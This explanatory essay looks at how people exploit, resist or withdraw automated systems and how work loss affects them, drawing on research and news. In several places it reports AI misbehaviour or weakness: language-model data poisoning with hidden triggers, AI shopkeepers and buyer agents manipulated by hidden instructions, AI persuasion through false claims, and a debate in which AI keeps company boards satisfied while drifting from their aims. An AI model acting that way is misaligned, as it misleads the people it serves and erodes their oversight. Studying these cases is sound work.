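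Groups can also interfere with one another. In experiments in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), the success rate of a group that succeeded almost every time on its own could fall to nearly 25 per cent when a second group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* that most of this research assumes a single group, while real movements usually consist of several groups with different sizes and strategies.

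*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) examines users who work together to correct a finished system's mistakes by changing the inputs they give it. It finds that a platform can block these users, but that doing so makes its own predictions less accurate. The platform may not want to block them anyway if their corrections improve its predictions. Users are likely to meet more resistance when they want something that costs the platform money.

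People with worse motives can use similar methods. Data poisoning means corrupting the data that a system learns from, often so that it responds to a hidden trigger. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that poisoning a larger language model did not take more corrupted documents, even though larger models train on much more text. They tested only a harmless response in fairly small models, so it is unclear how far this applies to the most capable ones. If it does, a few people who may represent no one but themselves could tamper with a model that millions use.

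### Drivers and traffic cones

Ride-hailing drivers have exploited a pricing system without any technical knowledge. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport switched off their apps together just before flights landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and a few minutes later the drivers logged back on to collect the higher rates. They said the companies paid them too little.

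This tactic resembled a very short strike and worked for much the same reasons. The drivers were waiting in the same car park, so they could agree on a time and see who broke the agreement, and the companies still needed them to drive. It raised drivers' pay for a few rides, mostly at passengers' expense, but gave drivers no say over how the companies set fares. Uber has since introduced upfront offers for many American drivers, which tie drivers' earnings less closely to what passengers pay.

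In July 2023 Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group opposed to robotaxis, began disabling Cruise and Waymo cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A car with a cone on it stayed where it was until someone removed the cone. Anyone could copy the method, and videos of it spread widely.

The cones drew attention to a wider political campaign, but they did not stop the companies. In August, California's regulators allowed both companies to charge for rides anywhere in the city at any hour. Cruise lost its permit to operate without drivers that October, after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo continued to expand.

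Regulators stopped every Cruise robotaxi in the state at once by suspending a permit, whereas a protester's cone stopped one car for a few minutes. The cars' brittleness helped to end Cruise's service mainly because a serious failure gave regulators a reason to act.

### AI shopkeepers

In 2025 Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment it called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. It also sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and the shop lost money.

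Anthropic reported on a second phase that December. The company had switched to newer models, given the AI better information about costs and made it follow stricter procedures. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although employees could still talk the AI into strange decisions. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested a similar shop in their newsroom and persuaded its AI to give away nearly everything, including a games console. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

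Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) tested what happens when AI agents act as both buyers and sellers in a simulated market of 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers had some businesses try to manipulate the buyers, for example with false credentials or hidden instructions. Some models sent all their payments to the manipulative business, while at least one resisted nearly every attempt. Many buyers also tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded sellers for speed more than quality.

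These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to manipulate. The experiments still show who exploits a brittle system and why. None of the exploiters was trying to get a shop assistant's job back. Anthropic's employees wanted a bargain or a joke, the journalists wanted to test the machine, and in the simulated market a dishonest rival gained at a customer's expense.

### From an exploit to a concession

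A strike gives workers leverage because they can offer to end it. Exploiting a flaw in an automated system gives people leverage only if they can make a similar offer, and they often can't. Suppose a tenants' group discovers that certain wording gets a landlord's AI to approve repairs, and offers to stop using it if the landlord puts a human in charge of repairs. If any tenant can use the same wording, the group can't promise that everyone will stop. The offer also reveals the flaw to the landlord, who can then fix it without giving the tenants anything.

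An exploit lasts longer if only a few people know about it, but secrecy prevents them from openly bargaining with it or using it to recruit supporters. This doesn't hinder fraudsters, who want money rather than concessions. They also have good reason to want the automated system to stay in place.

Exploits can preserve some human work by making automation less profitable. Suppose a shop saves £100,000 a year by replacing its assistants with an AI agent. If customers trick the agent out of £10,000 a year, the owner will put up with it. If they trick it out of £150,000, the owner would do better to bring the assistants back. But it may be cheaper to stop the agent from offering discounts, or to pay one person £30,000 to approve them. That person would have a job, and perhaps some leverage, but the other assistants would still be out of work.

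The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the number of flaws. Wang and colleagues could block the early-passing trick with a simple rule, but KataGo's developer spent more than a year training against the ring without eliminating it. A company can sometimes limit the damage in an afternoon by restricting what a system may do, even if a proper repair takes years. It can then install that repair in every copy of the system.

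Exploits that cause only damage may provoke a response that leaves people with less control. A company that fears manipulation can demand identification, monitor its customers more closely or close the accounts of people who behave oddly. People who rely on the system may also suffer. The machine-breakers ran some of the same risks, but an employer who met their demands could expect the attacks to stop.

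The strongest example of exploitation as resistance would be a group that doesn't rely on secrecy and can stop when it chooses. The airport drivers came close to this when they logged off to create a shortage. They relied on a weakness in the pricing software, but that weakness existed because the companies needed drivers. If the cars had driven themselves, nobody could have created a shortage this way.

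### When AI exploits people

People have predictable weaknesses too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

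The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. The models outperformed ordinary people by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters wrote longer messages with more facts, but did not become measurably more persuasive. The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it replied with nearly 300 words in less than a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to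 write 54.

The AI's speed let it make about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across all the human and AI persuaders, those who made more claims changed more minds. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making things up. Persuading someone with good information isn't exploitation, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. But someone who wanted to mislead people could exploit the same weakness.

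The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also persuade people to give money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also offered participants another £1 bonus and found no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations. Repeated conversations might have a longer-lasting effect, but the study did not test this.

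Even a short-lived effect could matter on the day of a strike ballot or a local vote. An employer could have an AI talk to every worker in the week before a union vote, which it could never afford to do with professional persuaders. The union could use AI too, so the advantage might go to whichever side had the better model or more access to voters. AI companies would have their own advantage, because they could decide which positions their models argue for.

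In one respect, people's weaknesses are harder to fix than those of machines. A company can update every copy of a program overnight, but even elite debaters did not match the AI after two days of coaching. However, people can refuse to talk to an AI, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to take part. Persuasion also has limits when people care about the result, as technology companies found in the local votes on data centres.

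The experiments also did not include anyone whom the participants already knew and trusted. A shop steward who has worked beside someone for ten years, or a neighbour who will also live next to the data centre, may be much harder for an AI to out-argue than a debating champion.

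## Can a society withdraw systems it has come to depend on?

People who can't trick or out-argue an automated system may still persuade a government to switch it off. Between November 2019 and August 2020, Australia, the Netherlands and Britain each withdrew an automated decision system after lawsuits or protests. In all three cases people could still do the work, but once a system has run for twenty years, the people who knew how may have retired.

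### Exam grades, welfare debts and fraud scores

The covid pandemic stopped England from holding exams in 2020, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, used an algorithm to award A-levels, the qualifications that decide most university places. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. In larger classes, the algorithm ignored the proposed grades and assigned grades by rank to match the school's results in earlier years. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could miss a top grade because nobody there had earned one before.

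Pupils received their results on 13 August, and nearly 40 per cent of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Pupils protested outside the Department for Education. On 17 August the government let them have their teachers' grades instead.

The government could give way in four days because Ofqual already had the teachers' grades on file. But under those grades, the share of A-levels graded A or A* rose to about 38 per cent, from 25 per cent a year earlier, and universities had to find room for thousands more students who now met their offers.

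Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted more than four years. It took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation treated her as earning A$500 a fortnight all year, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. The government sent her a bill, and she had to prove that she didn't owe the money, perhaps with payslips from years before. At its height, the scheme sent about 20,000 letters in a week, as many as the number of cases staff had previously checked by hand in a year.

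The letters reached people separately, and many assumed that they themselves had made a mistake. From 2017, a tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the rulings set no precedent and few people heard of them. The department kept relying on averaging alone until November 2019, days before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The government later agreed to repay A$721 million. In 2023 a royal commission, a powerful type of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel".

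The Dutch system SyRI combined government records, such as tax, benefits and housing data, to pick out possible welfare fraudsters, mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. Most people SyRI examined never knew about it. Dutch law lets civil-society groups challenge legislation in the public interest, so they could sue without first finding someone SyRI had wrongly accused. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, but parliament has since approved a broader data-sharing law that critics call "Super SyRI".

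| System | Visibility of the victims | Legal route | Human alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level algorithm | Pupils across England got their results on one morning | Threatened lawsuits, which never reached a ruling | Teachers' grades, already on file |
| Robodebt | Individual letters over several years | Tribunal rulings with no wider effect, then a test case | Slower checks by staff |
| SyRI | Most people never knew | A challenge to the legislation itself | Ordinary fraud investigators |

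How quickly each government gave way seems to have depended more on how visible the harm was than on whether the system was lawful. Robodebt was unlawful from the start, yet it lasted far longer than an exam algorithm that no court ever ruled on. The SyRI case suggests that a good legal route can work even when victims don't know they have been harmed, but that case took about two years.

The Australian government also had a reason to resist going back to manual checks, because it had already counted the expected savings in its budget. But nobody relied on these systems for anything they needed. Australia could stop issuing false debts without interrupting anyone's benefits, and SyRI had covered only a few neighbourhoods. A system that pays the benefits would therefore be much harder to withdraw.

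### How the alternative disappears

Suppose a city lets software decide claims for housing benefit. In the first year, the city could still give the work back to its caseworkers. After five years, some have retired and the others are out of practice. The city has also stopped hiring trainees, because the simple claims they used to learn on now go to the software. After fifteen years, only the software can read the records, landlords send their evidence in its format, and the company that trained new caseworkers has closed.

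An organisation can come to depend on AI without anyone planning it. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes two stages. In the first, masking, managers see that AI produces plausible work and conclude that it has replaced the people who used to do it. In the second, erosion, they stop hiring and training, and the organisation gradually loses people who can diagnose an unfamiliar fault or remember why someone built a system in a particular way. The organisation can keep up its normal output while losing the ability to recover when something breaks.

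Rohde's argument is conceptual, and most of his evidence comes from software. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had worked faster. Rohde warns against applying this result to all programmers, and the tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer hold. Better tools would make masking less of an error, because the AI really could do the work. But they would also give managers a stronger reason to stop training people, which would leave the organisation worse off if it had to work without AI.

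Jedlička includes lock-in among the social mechanisms that could change the course of AI. He also borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016) of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. The image fits adopting a system better than giving it up, because by the time the city in the example considers giving up its system, it has no caseworkers to go back to.

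### Finding polyps without AI

The best-known measurement of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's skill at this is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre, while the doctors were getting used to the AI.

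Before the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. After they began using it, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of 648 colonoscopies done without it. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors come to rely on the AI's markings and search less attentively without them.

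However, the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. Including those done with AI, the centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

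The results with AI switched on also fit the explanation poorly. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those examinations, below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have made up for the loss. Perhaps they searched less carefully even with its help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

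In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against blaming AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians.

A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using the AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

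| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. The less experienced doctors' figure was higher afterwards, mainly because those who found more polyps did a larger share of the examinations in the last phase. The difference almost disappeared once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination. Two of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

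The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may therefore fade once the AI is gone. This is encouraging, because doctors at a hospital that withdrew the system would also stop using it completely. But the Norwegian doctors had used AI for months rather than decades, and each had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

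Neither study included doctors who had trained with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five trials covering 3,158 patients and concluded that AI helps these endoscopists find more adenomas. According to the same analysis, the most important question for research is still how well they would later perform without AI. That question would matter more to a hospital that wanted to withdraw the system in 2045 than whether today's experts lose a little of their skill.

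### The production web

A hospital could at least borrow doctors from somewhere else. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagines a case in which there is nowhere else to turn. He tells several versions of a story about automated companies that he calls the production web. The version most relevant to withdrawal runs as follows:

1. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.
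2. Highly automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else.
3. They sell people large amounts of cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm.
4. Countries that regulate them strictly have to relax their rules or lose influence.
5. Some people ask their governments to shut the companies down. Governments find that they could do so only through civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive.
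6. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer live.

Critch gives arguments for the parts about competition. In one variation, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves to avoid being left behind. The outcome is the same each time, because any company or country that holds back loses ground to the others. He compares this to a group that keeps walking to a restaurant even if one member wanders off. If he is right, the process would continue even if a single company were stopped.

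Other parts of the story are assumptions. Critch doesn't show that a group of companies could run without outside human help, or that their facilities would be too well defended for a government to seize. He also assumes that people understand the danger only after they have become completely dependent. Cheap goods could plausibly delay that understanding, and in another version of the story the automated organisations give away cars and yachts to discourage homeowners from supporting regulation. But it's less clear why every government would give up its last independent source of food or electricity.

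In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people want, challenged the story by asking why the companies would stop serving their shareholders. An AI that served shareholders faithfully would compete just as hard as any other, but it would let them decide how to use the proceeds and would try to secure food or oxygen for them if either became scarce. In his view, competition explains why companies produce so much, but not why the benefits stop reaching people. That would require the AI systems to fail the people they work for, which is the ordinary problem of AI alignment rather than a new one caused by competition.

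Critch replied that company boards would gradually give up checking on their AI, because frequent checks would make them slower than their rivals. Each board would want the others to resume checking, but none could do so alone without falling behind. Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its board satisfied while drifting away from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

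He also doubted that companies would gain much by neglecting people. He roughly estimated that if an owner reinvested 95 per cent of his income while others reinvested 99 per cent, he would lose only about half his share of the economy by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. Owners could therefore afford to look after people for a very long time. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown if their own AI advisers honestly warned them of the danger.

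Christiano's objections make the story's ending much less convincing, but a society might still be unable to withdraw systems it depends on. Automated companies could serve their shareholders perfectly and still be impossible to shut down, because the country would go hungry without them. Most people own too few shares to have much say over what those companies do, so they could lose control over their food supply even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

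### Breaking a system that people need

The experiments on brittleness suggest that people will often find ways to make automated systems fail. But the people who depend on a system are usually the first to suffer when it fails, which is a problem for the resilience argument.

Suppose protesters disable a city's housing-benefit software in its first year. Caseworkers take over again, and the protest causes some inconvenience but little pressure. If the protesters disable it fifteen years later, the city has no other way to pay benefits, so the attack creates much more pressure. But 50,000 households may then miss their rent. If most of them could manage for only two weeks without a payment, and the software company could survive for a year without the contract, the protesters would have to give in long before the company did. Tenants threatened with eviction might also demand that the police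 arrest the protesters.

Strikes can have this effect too, but strikers can limit the harm. Nurses can keep an emergency ward open, and power workers can turn the electricity back on as soon as they reach an agreement. A group that corrupts a benefits database may not know how to repair it.

The dilemma is weaker when the people who object to a system get nothing from it. Workers lose little if software that times their toilet breaks stops working, and Australians on benefits lost nothing when Robodebt ended. The dilemma is also weaker when there is a substitute, as when Germany closed nuclear plants that were still running. It is strongest for systems that deliver something people need every day and that nobody else can supply. These systems also give their owners the most power.

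### Keeping people in reserve

One way to keep withdrawal possible is to keep enough people in practice to run a service without the machine. In a letter with the same title as the Polish colonoscopy study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use AI may usefully shift their attention to other parts of the job, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular work or simulations with the AI switched off. The Polish team replied that its study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that researchers first needed to establish whether the loss of skill was real.

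When doctors practise without AI, their patients may receive worse care. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors did no better with AI, so practising without it would probably make little difference to their patients. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of the relevant size in about eight more patients per hundred when they used AI, but they also most need to learn to work without it. Simulations would avoid this risk, but a hospital would have to pay for the doctors' time.

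Whether a reserve is worth paying for depends on how likely it is to be needed and who would bear the damage without it. Suppose the city could keep 20 caseworkers in practice for £800,000 a year, and that without them a sudden withdrawal of the software would cause £20 million of damage through two extra years of late and mistaken payments. The reserve is then worth its cost if the chance of needing it is above 4 per cent a year. But if tenants and landlords bear £15 million of the damage and the city only £5 million, the city saves money by dismissing the caseworkers unless that chance is above 16 per cent.

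A private company has even less reason to pay for a reserve, because it would then have higher costs than competitors without one. A government could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company to keep a reserve, just as it requires them all to follow hygiene rules. It could also charge the suppliers of essential systems for a public reserve. They would probably pass much of the charge on to their customers, but those customers have also gained from the cheaper service. If taxpayers paid instead, the reserve would be easy to cut, because a council could abolish it without visible harm in the first year.

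The reserve would bring some benefit even if nobody ever used it. A city that can do without a supplier can refuse a steep price rise or insist on changes to the software. That gives the city a reason to pay for at least part of the reserve itself.

The caseworkers would have to decide real claims regularly, and the city would have to keep its records in a form they could read. Even then, the caseworkers could not fully replace the software. Twenty people might handle the most urgent claims and train others while the other claimants waited.

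Keeping reserves for a whole economy would use up much of the money that automation had saved, and a country that did so might fall behind one that didn't. It would probably have to keep reserves for only a few services, such as food, electricity, payments and emergency medicine, and accept that it could not easily withdraw the systems that ran the rest.

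## Do people who lose work and influence revolt, withdraw or adapt?

A city will keep caseworkers in reserve only if enough people press for it, and losing work can make people less likely to press for anything. In the Great Depression, unemployment mostly left people resigned. More recently, European workers exposed to robots have changed how they vote, but often to support parties that focus more on immigration than on automation. People sometimes revolt over lost influence, even in rich places, but a revolt can leave them with less control than before.

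### Marienthal

Marienthal was an Austrian factory village whose only large employer, a textile mill, shut down in 1929 and 1930. By the winter of 1931, about three-quarters of its 478 families relied on unemployment benefits, which were small and eventually ran out. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel led a team from Vienna that studied the village over several months, and they published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* (The Unemployed of Marienthal) in 1933.

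The team kept a file on every family, recorded life histories, and asked people to write down how they spent a day and what they ate in a week. They also counted the books that the workers' library lent and timed people walking down the main street, so that some of their evidence didn't depend on what people told them. To win the villagers' trust, they handed out clothes and arranged free medical consultations.

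Although the villagers had far more free time, they did less with it. Library loans fell by almost half between 1929 and 1931. Men walked more slowly than women, who still had households to run, and about two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice along the way. People also lost interest in politics. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' main newspaper fell by about 60 per cent, more than twice the fall for a lighter paper. Villagers turned against one another too, making about three times as many reports of neighbours working while drawing benefits. Most of these reports proved unfounded.

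The researchers classified 100 families they had visited at home. They judged 48 to be resigned, meaning they kept their households in order but had stopped making plans. Another 25 were apathetic, 11 were in despair, and only 16 were "unbroken". These attitudes closely followed income. The unbroken families averaged 34 schillings a month per adult, and the apathetic ones averaged 19. The villagers had lost their work and most of their money at the same time, so the study can't show which loss discouraged them more.

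A study of one village in one winter is weak evidence, but other research from the period found similar results. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) cites a 1938 review of more than 100 studies, which generally found that unemployment led to apathy rather than political radicalisation. Lazarsfeld co-wrote that review, so it wasn't a fully independent check on his earlier work.

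Depression-era voters could still turn to extreme parties. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, found that unemployed Germans tended to switch to the Communists. The Nazis gained more from self-employed people, such as shopkeepers and small farmers, who had become poorer but could not be laid off. Someone too discouraged to attend a meeting may still vote, and voting takes much less effort than the organised resistance that the resilience argument depends on.

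### A guaranteed job in the same town

Ninety years later, Austria's public employment service ran the opposite experiment in Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, it offered a job to everyone in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. Some people took subsidized jobs with ordinary employers, but most joined a new social enterprise that renovated furniture, looked after public gardens and helped elderly residents. Each job paid the minimum wage for its occupation. People could refuse a job and keep their benefits, but nobody who received an offer after the preparatory training turned it down.

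Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, they compared the first group, many of whom were already working, with the second group, who had just begun training. They also surveyed similar unemployed people in nearby towns, who had no prospect of a guaranteed job.

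The first group had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the second. They also scored higher on an index of the benefits of work, based on Jahoda's later research (0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.57). The index covers money worries, activity, recognition, social contact, shared purpose and the structure of the day. The clearest improvements were in money worries and recognition. Shared purpose and daily structure also improved, but only 43 people answered these questions, and the gains were too small to rule out chance.

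The two groups rated their social status about equally, and both rated it higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. People may have felt better about their standing as soon as they knew a job was coming. Most of the benefits remained a year later. Over the whole programme, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere, and the programme did not appear to take jobs from other residents. Until the end of 2022, it cost an extra €388 per participant per month, which almost exactly matched the rise in participants' incomes.

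This is good evidence that people can recover from long unemployment if someone offers them suitable work. It is less clear whether they would then resist displacement, because the reported results don't cover voting or protest. The participants also didn't win these jobs for themselves, since the employment service chose to offer them and could stop doing so.

### Robots and the radical right

People who are worse off because of machines may respond by changing how they vote. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*.

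A voter's current job can hide the effect of robots. A welder who lost his job to a robot may now work as a security guard, and so look unaffected. The researchers therefore estimated what kind of job someone with each voter's characteristics would probably have held before robots spread. They combined this with how easily robots could do such jobs and how quickly the voter's country was installing robots.

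People with greater exposure on this measure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after allowing for other common explanations, including hostility to immigrants, anxiety about status, and globalisation. But the measure estimates who was vulnerable rather than recording who lost a job. It also covers industrial robots, which mostly affected factory workers, so office workers who lose their jobs to AI may react differently.

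Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, points out that many displaced workers turn to right-wing populists, even in countries that compensate them. This would be puzzling if they had lost only income, because these populists often oppose redistribution. One explanation is that welfare payments replace some of a worker's income but not the standing he had as a skilled man in a respected trade. A party that promises to restore the old order may therefore appeal to him more than one that promises higher payments.

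These votes show that people are unhappy, but they put little direct pressure on anyone to automate less. A government elected by these voters could restrict immigration without reducing automation.

### Why warnings change so little

The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether warning people about automation would change their policy views. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) reports that greater awareness of workplace automation neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies that would prepare workers for the change. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on immigration and trade even after they saw evidence that automation was a much greater threat to jobs.

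Both Zhang's results and the European ones can be right, because living through automation is different from reading about it. Suppose a car plant replaces 300 welders with robots over ten years. Some take worse jobs, shops close, and young people move away. The people who remain have good reason to be angry with the government, whether or not they blame the robots. Someone who reads a paragraph about automation in a survey has not lost her job, and she may expect other people to lose theirs first.

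*Misattributed blame?* argues that people who lose out economically often misidentify the cause, and so demand policies that do little to help them. It applies this argument to workers who blame globalisation for anxieties that come partly from automation. Politicians have a reason to encourage the mistake, because a tariff has an obvious foreign target, while a limit on robots would upset local employers.

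But *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, by Golin and Rauh, found that telling American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs did change how much taxation and government support they wanted. Workers who were more afraid of automation were also more likely to say they would join a union, retrain or change occupation, although this is only a correlation. Zhang asked about different policies, which may partly explain why the results differ.

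### Expecting AI to take jobs

Using AI can make people more supportive of a stronger safety net without making them more afraid. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults, in which some were given generative AI to use. Those who used it felt no more at risk than the others, and they became more positive about the technology and more supportive of progressive social policy.

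More recent work suggests that people can withdraw from politics because they expect AI to replace workers. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. In most of these countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held that view were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in political issues around technology. The paper also reports two preregistered experiments and concludes that the belief itself causes some of this dissatisfaction and disengagement.

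If so, the people most worried about displacement may be among the least likely to do anything about it. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* notes that these effects have appeared while AI has had only a limited impact on employment. People could therefore start to withdraw before they lose any work, when they still have the most leverage.

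The American votes against data centres in November 2026 seem to contradict this, since voters who disliked AI turned out and won. But those voters had a specific decision to make about a building near their homes, whereas someone who thinks AI will inevitably take her job has no such decision to make. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that the future of AI is not predetermined and that democratic choices can shape it. People in a town that had just stopped a data centre would find that easier to believe.

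People also want more than compensation. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments discuss AI and work, cites research in which citizens express views on regulating AI, slowing technological change and protecting jobs. Whether parties will take up these demands is still unclear. If they offer only retraining and benefits, no party will represent voters who want to slow AI down.

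### Whether comfort is enough

Three losses usually come together: income, the purpose and status that come from work, and influence over decisions. Separating them makes it easier to judge whether people would accept losing influence while staying well off.

The experiment that best separates the effects of work from those of income took place in refugee camps in Bangladesh. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, gave some Rohingya refugees paid work and gave others the same amount of money without work. Work improved people's well-being substantially more than money alone, and 66 per cent of those who worked were willing to continue without pay. However, refugees have unusually few other ways to fill their time, so people with other activities, such as gardening or singing in a choir, might miss work much less.

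Jacobs asked 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India how they would feel about giving up work. About three-quarters of workers said they would leave their current job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if the income were 120 per cent of their salary. Only 26 per cent valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits. A third valued it mainly for purpose, learning or a feeling of contributing to society, and the rest for the company of others or status.

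These answers suggest that a generous income would satisfy many people, at least at first. But Jacobs asked about a choice, and someone who would happily accept an offer to stop working might resent being replaced by a machine against her will. Google DeepMind, an AI company where Jacobs also works, supported the survey and has a commercial interest in how societies respond to automation, though the results offer little support to a company hoping that a basic income would be enough.

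Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept a smaller guaranteed income. Jacobs can't tell whether fear made them settle for less or whether pessimists expect less of everything. If fear is the reason, an employer or government could win people's consent for less money by first convincing them that resistance was hopeless. But people who valued their work for purpose, companionship or status reacted most strongly when they expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, becoming more pessimistic about politics and more inclined to call the system "rigged".

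There is less evidence on people who receive a guaranteed income. A German pilot paid people €1,200 a month for three years, and on average they kept working about as much as similar people who did not receive the money. *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), by researchers who helped evaluate both this pilot and the Austrian job guarantee, treats individual autonomy as a central question in judging such schemes. Participants in the German pilot kept a good deal of autonomy because they could use the money to change jobs or turn down a bad one, but people whom no employer needed would not have those options, even with the same income.

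| Evidence | What people lost, gained or considered | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Marienthal, 1931–32 | Lost work and most of their income | Nothing, because both went together |
| Job guarantee, Kasy and Lehner | Gained work and about €390 a month | Nothing, because both came together |
| Robots and voting in Europe | Greater exposure to automation | Exposure from several other causes, but not income from status |
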